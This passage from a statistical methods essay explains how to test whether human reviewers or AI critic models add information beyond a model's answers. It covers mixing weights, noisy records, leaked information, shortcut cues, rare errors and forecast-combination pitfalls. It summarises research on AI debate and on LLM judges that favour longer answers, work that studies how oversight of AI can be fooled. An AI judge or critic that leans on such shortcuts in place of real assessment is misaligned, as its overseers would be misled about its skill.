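Two related papers tested directly whether managers gave their own contribution too much weight, and both concluded that they did. *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast quality?* (2007) found that forecasts were about equally good on average with or without the managers. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010) found that the managers' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. (An SKU, or stock-keeping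 unit, is a single product as a warehouse counts it.)

*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) searched for the best weight, λ, on the managers' forecasts in 37 countries and at 12 forecast horizons, and found an average close to 0.5. These managers had received the model's forecast before making their own, so a λ of 0.5 means that they moved about twice as far from the model as they should have. It is not evidence for the half-and-half rule.

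The same paper reports that a combination beat both forecasts in 89% of the 444 cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the weights were chosen and scored on the same sales. A manager with no useful information will still get a positive estimated weight about half the time. The search also covered only weights from 0 to 1, so it could not have detected a manager who adjusted too little.

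It is less clear why people overweight their own judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, attributes most of the underuse of AI predictions to people's overconfidence in their own information, and less to distrust of the AI. The sales managers may also have counted the same evidence twice. Past sales already determined the model's forecast, so managers who looked at them again would be adjusting for something the model had included.

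Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments to the algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped. The study found only weak evidence that forecasters effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

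This is more pessimistic than the 85 positive results, but the two findings are compatible. Comparing the errors of adjusted and unadjusted forecasts measures information and mixing weight together. Fully adopting the overseer's report beats the model only if the best λ is above 0.5, so a manager whose best λ is 0.4 adds information but still makes the forecast worse. Fildes and colleagues also found that a bias-correction procedure improved the adjusted forecasts, so the company could have predicted and undone at least some of the damage.

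### Why stored forecasts do not reveal the weight

It is tempting to estimate w by regressing r on b and reading a slope near 1 as a sign of copying. But the slope is

(1 − w) + wκ,

where κ is the slope from regressing s on b. A slope of 0.9 could come from an overseer with w = 0.1 whose own judgement is unrelated to the model's (κ = 0). It could equally come from one who never looked at the model (w = 1) but relied on much the same evidence (κ = 0.9).

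Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, faced this problem with 7,250 series of forecasts from the same pharmaceutical company. They wrote the expert's forecast as

expert forecast = α + β × model forecast + intuition,

where β corresponds to 1 − w. To separate β from the effect of shared evidence, they needed an instrument, a variable that affects the model's forecast but is unrelated to the expert's intuition. They used the model's most recent known error. In 3,023 of the series, however, its correlation with the estimated intuition was above 0.3 or below −0.3. They acknowledged that some of the estimates of β could therefore be wrong, but had no better instrument.

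The estimates suggested that β was probably 1 in about 37% of the series. The others were split almost evenly between values above and below 1, although no mixing weight between 0 and 1 can produce a β above 1. Few estimates were close to 0, which suggested that almost all managers used the model to some extent. But *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts relative to model forecasts?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) describes a survey in which only 20 of 42 experts said they took the model's forecast as an input. Some may have misdescribed what they did, and others may have ignored the model and arrived at similar numbers because they looked at the same past sales, but the stored forecasts can't be used to tell these cases apart.

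Legerstee and colleagues calculated directly that adding the experts' intuition reduced the forecast error in only about 13% of the series. They again tested the intuition at full strength, so intuition that would have reduced the error at a third of its size counts as a failure.

Mixing weights can also change over time. Legerstee's thesis describes 21 of the company's experts who received feedback and training, including an explanation of how the software worked, in September 2007. Over the next three months, their forecasts stayed closer to the model's and became substantially more accurate. If the company had been correcting for the experts' old habits by moving every forecast halfway back toward the model's, it would have needed a new λ after the training.

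### A fixed weight when private information comes and goes

A constant w simplifies the analysis, but it is a poor way to oversee a model. Overseers are most useful when they know something the model could not, which happens on only some items.

Suppose a manager has private information about 20% of products, such as a hospital's plan to change suppliers, that will move sales 10 units up or down from the model's forecast. Her forecasts include this information, but they also contain noise with a standard deviation of 5 on every product. If she gives her forecasts the same weight w on every product, the best w is 0.44, and she removes 44% of the squared error that her information could remove. This weight defers to the model too much on the products she knows about and too little on the others. If she instead keeps the model's forecast wherever she has no private information, the best w on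 the remaining products is 0.8, and she removes 80%.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use "naive advice weighting" to describe people averaging their own predictions with an algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they have valuable private information. Participants in their online experiment tended to do this when predicting demand for 20 products, which raised prediction error by 20–61%.

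Telling participants which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. In another experiment, steering people away from averaging and asking them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced error by 34%. The tax company could do something similar by showing the reviewer which documents the model had read and asking what she knows that is not in them.

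A pooled regression on overseers who naively average their own estimate with the model's answer is a valid test of whether they add information. However, the measured gain understates how much they know, because the regression applies one coefficient to items with and without private information. If overseers depart from the model's answer only when they have private information, the mixing weight w varies across items, but a disagreement is then a much better sign that the model is wrong.

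### Designs that recover the weight

The most direct solution is to elicit the overseer's judgment independently of the model's answer. The analyst can then use s in place of r in any of the tests, so w no longer matters.

If the reviewer then sees the model's estimate and gives a second judgement, the company has s, b and r for the same item and can calculate

w = (r − b)/(s − b).

With b = 0.9, s = 0.5 and r = 0.8, w is 0.25. The ratio becomes erratic when s and b are close, so it is better to regress r − b on s − b across many items and use the slope. Kovach and colleagues collected 60,252 pairs of judgements with this before-and-after design. Each judgement was equally likely to determine a participant's payment, so participants had no reason to be careless with the first.

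Someone who has just written down a figure may be reluctant to abandon it, so the measured w may be higher than in ordinary work, where the reviewer sees the model's estimate from the start. The design also takes more of her time, although a random sample of items is enough.

Randomly showing or hiding the model's estimate avoids asking for two judgements. On items where it is hidden, regressing the reviewer's reports on b gives κ. Where it is shown, the same regression gives (1 − w) + wκ. Therefore

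w = (1 − slope when shown) / (1 − slope when hidden).

If the slopes are 0.9 and 0.6, w is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. This calculation is valid only if s is the same in both conditions, and it won't be if the reviewer reads less carefully when an answer is already on the screen.

The company can check for this by comparing the gain from adding r to b when the reviewer has seen the estimate and when she hasn't. Constant mixing would leave the gain unchanged. If the gain is smaller when she has seen the estimate, her knowledge is being lost through reduced effort, a varying w or noise in her reports. Tiwari and colleagues recorded this kind of fall in the gain when they showed language models an existing forecast.

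Experimenters can also vary what the overseer knows. Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they received contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' average performance, but the predictions did not. Varying both shows whether an overseer contributes extra evidence or a different reading of the same evidence, which w alone cannot show.

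The third design is to perturb the advice. The company adds a random amount z to the model's estimate before showing it, so the report becomes

r = (1 − w)(b + z) + ws.

Regressing r on z gives a slope of 1 − w. For example, if the company randomly raises or lowers the displayed tax bill by $200, the two displayed amounts differ by $400. If the reviewer's reports average $300 more after an increase than after a decrease, then 1 − w is 300/400 and w is 0.25. Because z is random, it is unrelated to anything the reviewer knows, which was not true of Legerstee and colleagues' instrument. The method does not need s, or any assumption about how s relates to b.

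Perturbation means showing reviewers false figures, so the company should use it only on old or practice cases and tell reviewers beforehand that some figures may be altered. The changes must be small, because a reviewer who notices an implausible figure will give it less weight than usual. If w varies, the estimate is an average, and the company needs enough items to estimate w separately for each reviewer and each range of b.

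Once w is known, the analyst can multiply the coefficient on r by w to get the coefficient on s. In the example, 2 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.5 both give 0.2, so the two reviewers are equally informative despite their different coefficients on r. The analyst can also reconstruct s on each item as b + (r − b)/w, but this multiplies any noise in the report by 1/w. At w = 0.1, a rounding error of 2 percentage points becomes an error of 20 percentage points.

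## How the test can find information that is not there

Noise in an overseer's reports hides some of what she knows, but noise in the company's record of the model's answers can make an overseer who knows nothing new look well informed. Mistakes in the analysis can do this too, such as using a miscalibrated b, scoring the gain on the items used for fitting, or testing many reviewers and reporting the one who passes. The problems below are in the data, and collecting more of the same data only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

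### A noisy record of the model's answer

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its estimate can change each time it runs on the same question. Let g be its average estimate of a customer's tax bill over a very large number of runs. The company stores the estimate from one run, so b is g plus noise. The overseer is a second copy of the same model, which reads the same documents without seeing b, so r is also g plus noise. Suppose g has a variance of 1 across customers, each noise term is independent with a variance of 0.25, and the final bill y is g plus an unpredictable error.

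The second copy knows nothing that the first does not. But b and r measure g equally well, so a regression of y on both must give them the same coefficient, β. Least squares chooses β so that the remaining error is uncorrelated with b, which requires

Cov(b, y) = β[Var(b) + Cov(b, r)], or 1 = β(1.25 + 1).

Both coefficients are therefore 0.44. If the unpredictable error has a variance of 1, a sample of 1,000 customers will give r a t-statistic of about 9.

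Two noisy readings estimate g better than one, reducing the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.11. But this improvement doesn't show that the overseer has information the model lacks, because the company could get the same reduction by running the model twice.

Psychologists run into the same problem when they test whether a new measure has "incremental validity", meaning that it predicts an outcome beyond what existing measures predict. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The correlation between sales and deaths was −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature, but 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt. Over 10,000 simulations, the version with heat ratings produced a spurious correlation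 92% of the time.

The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4, which means that 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature. The tax company's record of its model has a reliability of 1/1.25, or 0.8. That is too low for this purpose, although psychologists conventionally accept it. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two measures of a single trait, each with a reliability of 0.8, where the trait has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. They calculated that with 300 people, both measures get significant coefficients more than 65% of the time, and most readers would conclude that they measure different things. The false alarm rate rises with the sample size. It usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because very noisy measures cannot predict anything and very precise ones leave little of the trait's effect to be wrongly credited to a second measure.

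The problem also appeared in real data from 604 people who had taken two rival personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's extraversion score seemed to predict many behaviors independently of the other's. This almost never happened once the analysis allowed for measurement error.

Finance has a parallel in implied volatility. This is a forecast of how much a stock index will fluctuate, calculated from the price of options on the index. Researchers have long compared it with past volatility by running the same regression of outcomes on two forecasts. Christensen and Prabhala (1998), in *The relation between implied and realized volatility*, report that earlier work had found little or no information in implied volatility beyond past volatility. They found instead that implied volatility was the better forecast, and that in some regressions past volatility added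 nothing.

Corrado and Miller (2005), in *The Forecast Quality of CBOE Implied Volatility Indexes*, showed that noise biases these regressions. Even if implied volatility is an unbiased forecast, noise pushes its coefficient below one and the coefficient on past volatility above zero. In one of their regressions for the S&P 500, covering 1995 to 2003, past volatility had a coefficient of 0.27, which fell to almost exactly zero when they corrected for noise. But none of their other nine uncorrected regressions had a significantly positive coefficient on past volatility, and they concluded that the bias had largely disappeared from these data after 1995.

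The correction probably matters more where trading is thin and prices are noisier. Strunk Hansen (2001), in *The relation between implied and realised volatility*, studied options on a Danish share index and found that the conclusion depended critically on how the analyst treated measurement error. But Penttinen (2001), in *Unrealized expectations of jumps in volatility*, cites work on currency options in which measurement errors of a reasonable size could not explain the bias in implied volatility.

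### Running the model again

A company can usually run its model again, whereas an analyst can't get a second price from the option market. Averaging k runs divides the noise variance by k. The table shows how averaging changes the coefficient on r for two overseers. One is the second copy of the model. The other has information about a component of the final bill that the model has no information about. This component has a variance of 0.25, and her estimate is g plus the component plus noise that also has a variance of 0.25.

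| Runs averaged to get b | Coefficient on the second copy | Coefficient on the informed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

As the number of runs increases, the copy's coefficient keeps falling towards zero, while the informed overseer's levels off. More items require more runs. With ten runs, the copy's expected t-statistic is about 1.5 for 1,000 customers but 4.6 for 10,000.

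With only one extra run, the analyst can instead enter a second run of the model in the regression as if it were an overseer, and compare its gain with the real overseer's. In the example, the second run also gets a coefficient of 0.44, so the same coefficient for r would not be evidence of new knowledge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a control of this kind in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They compared debate, in which a critic assesses a model's answer before a judge rules on it, with "consultancy", in which the model argues for its answer unopposed. Because debate uses a second model, they also ran preliminary tests with a second independent consultant in place of the critic.

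The second run has to be a fair comparison for the overseer. A critic that privately averages five runs has a noise variance of 0.05 and would cut the error in estimating g from 0.20 to 0.04, compared with 0.11 for a single extra run. It would beat the second run without adding any new kind of information. A human reviewer who does worse than a second run may still know something that no number of runs would reveal. The comparison is therefore better at showing whether she is worth her cost than whether she has new information.

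Two runs are also enough to correct the regression, if the overseer saw neither of them:

1. Regress the first run on the second run and r, and keep the fitted values.
2. Regress y on those fitted values and r.

This is the instrumental-variables method that Corrado and Miller used, with the second run as the instrument. It works because the two runs share g but not noise. In the example, the fitted values get a coefficient of 1 and r gets 0. If the overseer saw the first run, her report may contain some of its noise, and the correction then fails.

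Accounting for noise requires more data. In simulations by Westfall and Yarkoni in which the existing measure had a strong influence, detecting a small real contribution (a partial correlation of 0.1) required about 800 observations when that measure was perfectly reliable, about 1,600 at a reliability of 0.8, and apparently tens of thousands at 0.4. An analyst who has only one run per item and can't rerun the model can, as they advise, repeat the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities. If r stays significant only when the assumed reliability is above, say, 0.95, the evidence is weak.

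Rounding creates the same problem without any randomness. Suppose the company stores only whether g is above or below average, and g is normally distributed. The second copy's coefficient then rises from 0.44 to 0.59, because a yes or no discards about a third of the variance in g. Rerunning the model won't reveal this if every run gives the same answer, because the second run adds no information, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that r's contribution is genuine. The company has to store the unrounded value of g.

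### Outcomes that the overseer helped to decide

A company will probably notice if it has used the overseer's verdicts as the outcomes, but this is harder to spot when only a few outcomes come from those verdicts. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 answers a 0.9 probability of being correct, and 900 are correct. The overseer rejects 200 of the 1,000 at random. An auditor then judges which answers were correct, but she cannot decide on one in ten, and for those she uses the overseer's verdict.

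The file will show that 91% of approved answers were correct, but only 81% of rejected ones. An approval appears to multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.4. The log-likelihood gain is 0.007 nats per answer, which is statistically significant by a wide margin. The swap test would also give a false positive, because it uses the same outcomes.

Hiding the verdicts from the auditor prevents this but doesn't make her independent of the reviewer. She may still make the same mistakes, especially if both learned tax law from the same outdated manual. Radiologists who set the standard for other radiologists may also share their mistakes. The risk is obvious when one language model acts as the critic and another from the same family labels the outcomes.

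One safeguard is to look for outcomes that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied why teams of AI agents fail at long tasks, and used a language model to label 95 failed runs. They compared its labels with existing human labels, and also ran a simple text search of the raw logs. The search showed that 26 of 58 runs in one group had ended when a content filter shut down the agent in charge, after which the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers had mostly blamed a different agent for these failures. A human reviewer who made the same error would have scored better on a test based on their labels.

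Elasky and colleagues avoided judgement by using programming problems and visual puzzles, whose answers a program can check. However, a language model wrote the test cases for the programming problems, so the check is not entirely free of AI influence. A flaw that neither those tests nor an AI critic detected would still count in the critic's favor.

The tax company can estimate how much the auditor's labels inflate the reviewer's gain by using answers that have both an official ruling and an auditor's label. It computes the gain once with the rulings and once with the auditor's labels. If the gain is much larger with the auditor's labels, the excess probably reflects agreement between a similar reviewer and auditor rather than knowledge of the tax law.

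### Information the model was never given

Suppose the reviewer can open the customer's file, but the model sees only the question. Her verdicts will add information, and the statistics will be sound. But if the company credits her judgement with a gain that anyone holding the file could have produced, it misinterprets the result. It might then hire more reviewers when it should have given the model the file.

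To separate the two, the company can run the model again with the file and compute a new forecast, b′. If r adds information to b but not to b′, the gain comes from access to the file. If privacy rules keep the file from the model, the company can instead withhold it from the reviewer on a random sample of answers and measure how much of her gain remains. The company needs to do the same for search engines and phone calls to the customer.

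Research on debate has faced this problem. In many experiments, AI debaters argued about a passage that the judge could not read. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had a smaller advantage when the judge could read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters passing on evidence. In their own experiments, the judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden source material to report.

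Unequal access can also come from timing. A reviewer who works a week after the model may have read a ruling that did not exist when the model answered. Time stamps on b and r will reveal this, but they help less when the overseer is a language model tested on old questions. The test then depends on the overseer not knowing what happened next. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways such knowledge can leak in.

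Some leaks are logical, because the fact that a question has been settled can reveal its answer. For example, a forecaster tested in 2025 on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could not otherwise have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Their remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

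Search tools also leak later information, even when restricted to old pages. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began. This second kind of leak can happen even when every page is dated correctly, because today's search engine ranks old pages using what people have since come to care about. A fixed archive of dated news solves the problem of misdated pages but not necessarily the ranking problem.

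A model's training data may include events after its stated knowledge cutoff. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about later events. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This may have been a guess, since a visit was already under discussion in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody has since added newer facts to its standing instructions.

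Suppose an overseer has leaked answers to a fraction f of the questions and copies the baseline forecast on the rest. On the leaked questions, its disagreement with the baseline exactly cancels the baseline's error. If those questions are as hard as the rest, the Brier score falls by the same fraction f. A leak on only 3.35% of questions could then produce an improvement as large as the one Tiwari and colleagues report. Their language models disagreed with the baseline in unhelpful ways on many questions, so a real leak would have had to be larger.

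Tiwari and colleagues also took more precautions than most. The models had no search tool, and each model's stated training cutoff fell at least 31 days before the forecast date. Market prices came from that date or earlier, and for US economic data they used the figures available at the time instead of later revisions. They acknowledge that these steps cannot rule out that the models' training data contained information about the outcomes.

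A language model may also have been trained on other people's forecasts. Many test questions come from public prediction sites, where people may have been betting and explaining their reasoning for years. If the base model is a statistical formula, a language model that reproduces the crowd's probabilities will seem to add a lot of information, but the company would be paying for forecasts it could look up.

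### Verdicts that stand in for something simpler

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of its 900 answers. It is right on 540 of 600 questions about income tax and 180 of 300 about sales tax, so 0.8 is correct on average. A reviewer who dislikes sales tax rejects every answer about it without reading any of them, and approves the rest. The odds of being correct are 6 times as high for the answers she approves as for those she rejects, and her verdicts add 0.059 nats per answer, more than the careful reviewer Ines added. Recalibrating b alone doesn't change this result, because b is the same for every answer.

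The company could have obtained all of this from a column giving the topic of each question. To control for this, the analyst can add such columns to both regressions, with and without r, and see whether r still adds anything. In this case it cannot, because the reviewer always gives the same verdict within each topic. Topic, answer length, the number of dollar amounts and the customer's type of business are natural candidates. In a swap test, the analyst can match pairs on these features as well as on b.

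Answer length can distort the test when the overseer is an AI system, because language models acting as judges tend to favor longer answers. If the base model writes at length when it knows the subject and briefly when it doesn't, a judge with this bias will appear to recognize correct answers. Its apparent skill would disappear if the company asked the base model to keep every answer to 200 words.

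The test questions can contain shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues examined forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, and the questions were often oddly specific, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could answer the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset with over 80% accuracy. An overseer could do well on them by learning how the questions were written, with no insight into the events. A good way to check for this is to train a simple classifier on the wording and enter its predictions beside b.

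The simplest shortcut is to approve everything. This can't produce a false positive in the regression, but a judge who does it is right 90% of the time if 90% of answers are correct. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues scored their judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for correct answers with a score for wrong ones and would give this judge only 0.47.

Which columns to include is partly a matter of judgement. The company should add only what it could easily record without the overseer. If someone has to read the whole answer to fill in a column headed "contains an arithmetic error", then controlling for that column removes the knowledge the company hired the reviewer to provide. The columns also have to be accurate. If a keyword search assigns the topics and gets a quarter of them wrong, a reviewer who rejects all sales tax answers will still appear to add information, because the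 topic column only partly controls for the real topic.

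## How the test can miss information that is there

The sample may be too small to detect the information an overseer adds. This is most likely when the base model is good, because it makes few errors for her to catch. A result that is not statistically significant therefore does not show that she adds nothing.

### Few errors to learn from

Suppose the tax company's model answers 10,000 questions, gives every answer a probability of 0.98, and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer flags 550 answers:

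| Verdict | Answers | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 550 | 60 | 490 | 10.9% |
| Not flagged | 9,450 | 140 | 9,310 | 1.5% |

A flag multiplies the odds of an error by 8.1, so her verdicts are informative even though most of her flags are false alarms. But suppose the company pays experts to check only 200 randomly chosen answers. That sample will contain about four errors. She catches 30% of errors, so there is a 65% chance she flagged at most one of the four. Someone who flagged 5.5% of answers at random would catch at least one of the four 20% of the time. So the company will usually see a result that chance could easily explain.

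To find the sample it needs, let p be the overall error rate, q the share of answers flagged, and p₁ and p₂ the error rates among flagged and unflagged answers. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives

n ≈ [(1.96√V₀ + 0.84√V₁) / (p₁ − p₂)]²,

where V₀ = p(1 − p)/[q(1 − q)] and V₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)/q + p₂(1 − p₂)/(1 − q). Here V₀ is 0.377 and V₁ is 1.78, so the company needs about 610 answers, which would contain about 12 errors. A 90% chance takes about 960 answers. The formula is rough when errors are this few, so 1,000 answers would be a sensible minimum. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 3 to 22. A weaker reviewer who also flagged 550 answers but caught only 30 of the errors would need a sample of about 3,100.

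What limits the test is the number of errors. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that the information in such data grows with the number of rare cases, not with the total number of observations. In the example, the variance of the estimated log odds ratio is

1/60 + 1/490 + 1/140 + 1/9,310 = 0.026,

and the 200 errors account for 92% of it. Collecting more correct answers would barely help.

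If the company already knows which old answers were wrong, it could save the reviewer time by giving her all 200 errors mixed with 2,000 correct answers. *ReLogit*, a guide to logistic regression for rare events, recommends this approach of keeping all the events and only a sample of the rest. The standard error of the log odds ratio would be 0.19, compared with 0.16 for all 10,000 answers and 0.34 for 2,200 answers chosen at random. Errors are overrepresented in this sample, so the analyst must give each correct answer a weight of 4.9 before estimating probabilities or the log-likelihood gain. *Mastering Rare Event Analysis* (2024) uses an initial random sample of the non-events to work out which others are most worth including. One drawback is that a reviewer who sees an error in every 11 answers may become more suspicious than one who sees an error in every 50.

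More often the company has the verdicts and must pay to learn the truth, so it should sample flagged and unflagged answers separately. Checking about 100 of each gives roughly the same chance of detecting her information as checking 610 answers at random. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns labels that an AI system assigns to records, also splits its audit sample by whether the AI flagged the record. In one of its examples, the procedure gives no conclusion because a 400-record pilot finds only four missed cases. An analyst with only four errors should also draw no conclusion.

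Tiwari and colleagues' study shows how a test with too few questions might miss a real gain. They set aside 1,173 later questions as a separate check. On these, they measured a Brier score gain of 0.00227, close to the 0.00254 in their main data, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. At that level of noise, they would have needed about 3,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

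### Forecasts that almost agree

An overseer who rarely differs from the model gives the analyst little to work with. The standard error of the combination weight λ is roughly

(standard deviation of the model's errors) / (typical disagreement × √n).

Suppose the model's estimates of tax bills have errors with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the overseer's estimates typically differ from the model's by only $100. With 1,000 customers, the standard error of λ is 0.32. If the estimate of λ is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.12, so the analyst cannot tell whether the company should ignore the overseer or use her estimates instead of the model's.

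The company can estimate the gain much more precisely. The gain equals λ² times the mean squared disagreement, so even a λ of 1.12 would reduce the model's mean squared error by only 1.3%, lowering the typical error from $1,000 to about $994. The company can conclude that she makes little difference to its estimates, even though it knows almost nothing about how much weight she deserves.

A high correlation between b and r does not always cause this problem. If tax bills vary by $10,000 from customer to customer and the overseer typically disagrees with the model by $1,000, the correlation between their estimates is about 0.995. But the disagreements are now as large as the model's errors, and the standard error of λ is only 0.03.

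The test can also miss information when two overseers are near-duplicates. Suppose a company tests two critic models whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.95 after the analyst removes what b predicts. Each has a t-statistic of 3 when tested without the other. With both in the regression, each has a t-statistic of only about 0.5, because each adds little to what the other already provides. The company might then discard both. A joint test avoids this mistake, since the chi-squared statistic for the pair is 9.2, above the 5% threshold of 6.0.

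*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* notes that highly correlated forecasts are likely to get negative weights unless the analyst rules them out. A negative weight on one of two similar critics is therefore not good evidence that this critic is misleading.

### Differences hidden by a single weight

A single weight understates an overseer who is useful on some kinds of item but not on others. In symbols, the gain from separate weights that Tiwari and colleagues derived is

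Σ πₖAₖ(λₖ − λ)²,

where πₖ is group k's share of all items, Aₖ its mean squared disagreement, λₖ its best weight and λ the best single weight.

Suppose 80% of bills concern income tax, where the reviewer adds nothing (λ₁ = 0) and the mean squared disagreement is 1. The other 20% concern sales tax, where her best weight is 0.5 and the mean squared disagreement is 4. The best single weight is 0.25, which reduces the overall mean squared error by 0.1, while using a separate weight for each topic reduces it by 0.2. An analyst who pools the two topics will miss half of what she contributes, and may need a much larger sample to detect the rest.

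A way to test for such differences comes from Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. Their null hypothesis is that nothing known in advance predicts which of two forecasts will be more accurate. The test has three steps:

1. For each item, compute the model's loss minus the overseer's.
2. Choose a few variables known before the outcome, such as a constant and a marker for sales tax.
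3. Multiply the loss difference by each variable, and test whether the products all average zero.

The test statistic is n times the R² from regressing a column of ones on the products. The analyst compares the statistic to a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per variable.

Suppose there are 500 questions on sales tax and 500 on income tax. The reviewer's loss is 0.02 lower than the model's on sales tax and 0.02 higher on income tax, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each topic. The overall average difference is zero, so an ordinary comparison detects no difference. The conditional test statistic is 9.9, above the 5% threshold of 6.0. *Conditional Method Confidence Set* (2025) simulates the same pattern, with two methods that are equally accurate overall although each is better in one of two states.

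Giacomini and White warn that the test may have no power to detect differences linked to a variable the analyst left out, and that including irrelevant variables reduces its power. They also suggest regressing the loss differences on the chosen variables to decide which forecast to use next time. The company could use this regression to decide which topics to send to the reviewer.

The null hypothesis is hard to satisfy. Giacomini and White prove that two different forecasts have equal expected squared error on every item only if the expected outcome always lies halfway between them. In that case, λ is 0.5 and each forecast adds information to the other. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the null hypothesis cannot hold when forecasters re-estimate their models on a moving window of data, and that it fails for many common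 processes even without estimation. To test for incremental information, the analyst can replace the loss difference with the product (y − b)(r − b) from the encompassing test. If b is calibrated within each topic and the reviewer adds nothing, these products average zero on both topics.

### Why fitted weights often disappoint

Each extra group or reviewer adds a weight to estimate. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts beats a combination with carefully estimated weights, a finding they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a review of 32 papers, which concluded that complexity harmed accuracy in most cases.

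Estimation error explains much of the puzzle. On new items, each estimated weight adds about 1/n of the remaining error variance to the mean squared error. If a company estimates weights for 20 reviewers from 200 bills and makes them sum to one, it estimates 19 free weights and adds about 9.5%. Equal weights avoid this added error. They are rarely the best weights, but mean squared error changes little near its minimum, so moderately wrong weights may add little error.

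The same flatness makes nearby weights hard to tell apart. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated combinations of two forecasts in which the best weight was 0.25. They tested whether a combination with an estimated weight was more accurate than one with equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for estimation and half for testing, the test detected the difference less than 50% of the time. The paper shows that estimating the forecasting models and the weights together can solve the problem, but a company that takes its model's answers and its reviewer's verdicts as given cannot do this.

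If a fitted combination fails to beat an equal average of b and r, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the overseer adds nothing. The overseer may still be adding a great deal, because the average also uses her estimate. The analyst should compare the combination with the recalibrated model alone.

Shrinkage can reduce the error that comes from estimating weights. Tiwari and colleagues moved each source's weights towards the weights for all sources. They gave the source's own estimate a share of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of past questions, so the two estimates counted equally at 50 questions. Lee and Lee started from the simple average and added only the individual deviations that helped predict its errors. This improved on the simple average on monthly US economic data.

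Estimation error also makes it harder to detect information on held-out items. Suppose the right weight on a reviewer's estimates would reduce the error variance by 0.2%. Estimating that weight from 500 bills adds about 0.2% back, so on new bills the company will see no improvement on average. Clark and West (2007), in *Approximately normal tests for equal predictive accuracy in nested models*, correct for this. Let ŷ₁ be the prediction from b alone and ŷ₂ the prediction from b and r. For each held-out item, the analyst computes

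f = (y − ŷ₁)² − [(y − ŷ₂)² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

and tests whether the average is above zero. The last term removes the noise that the extra coefficient adds to the larger model's predictions. Multiplying out the squares gives

f = 2(y − ŷ₁)(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁),

so this is an encompassing test with ŷ₂ in place of r.

Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra variables were useless and a correct test would have given false alarms 10% of the time. The median false-alarm rate was about 8% with the correction and below 1% without it. A test that gives so few false alarms will also miss many real effects.

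The average of f should not be reported as the size of the gain. When the weight on r is the only extra coefficient, the expected value of that average is twice the gain from knowing the right weight. To decide whether to use the fitted combination now, a company needs the uncorrected comparison, because the combination's predictions will contain the estimation error.

### Outcomes that a rejection hides

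The selective labels problem, in which the company never learns whether blocked answers were right, can hide a reviewer's contribution. Every answer with a known outcome was approved, so no test can compare approvals with rejections.

Withholding the answers that Ines rejects can also make the model look better than it is. She approved 230 of the answers that the model scored at 0.6, and 61% of those were correct. If the company withholds the rest, the model will seem well calibrated at 0.6, although only 40% of all answers with that score were correct. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the general problem. A model trained on such data learns how often something happens among the cases that people selected, which may differ from how often it happens overall.

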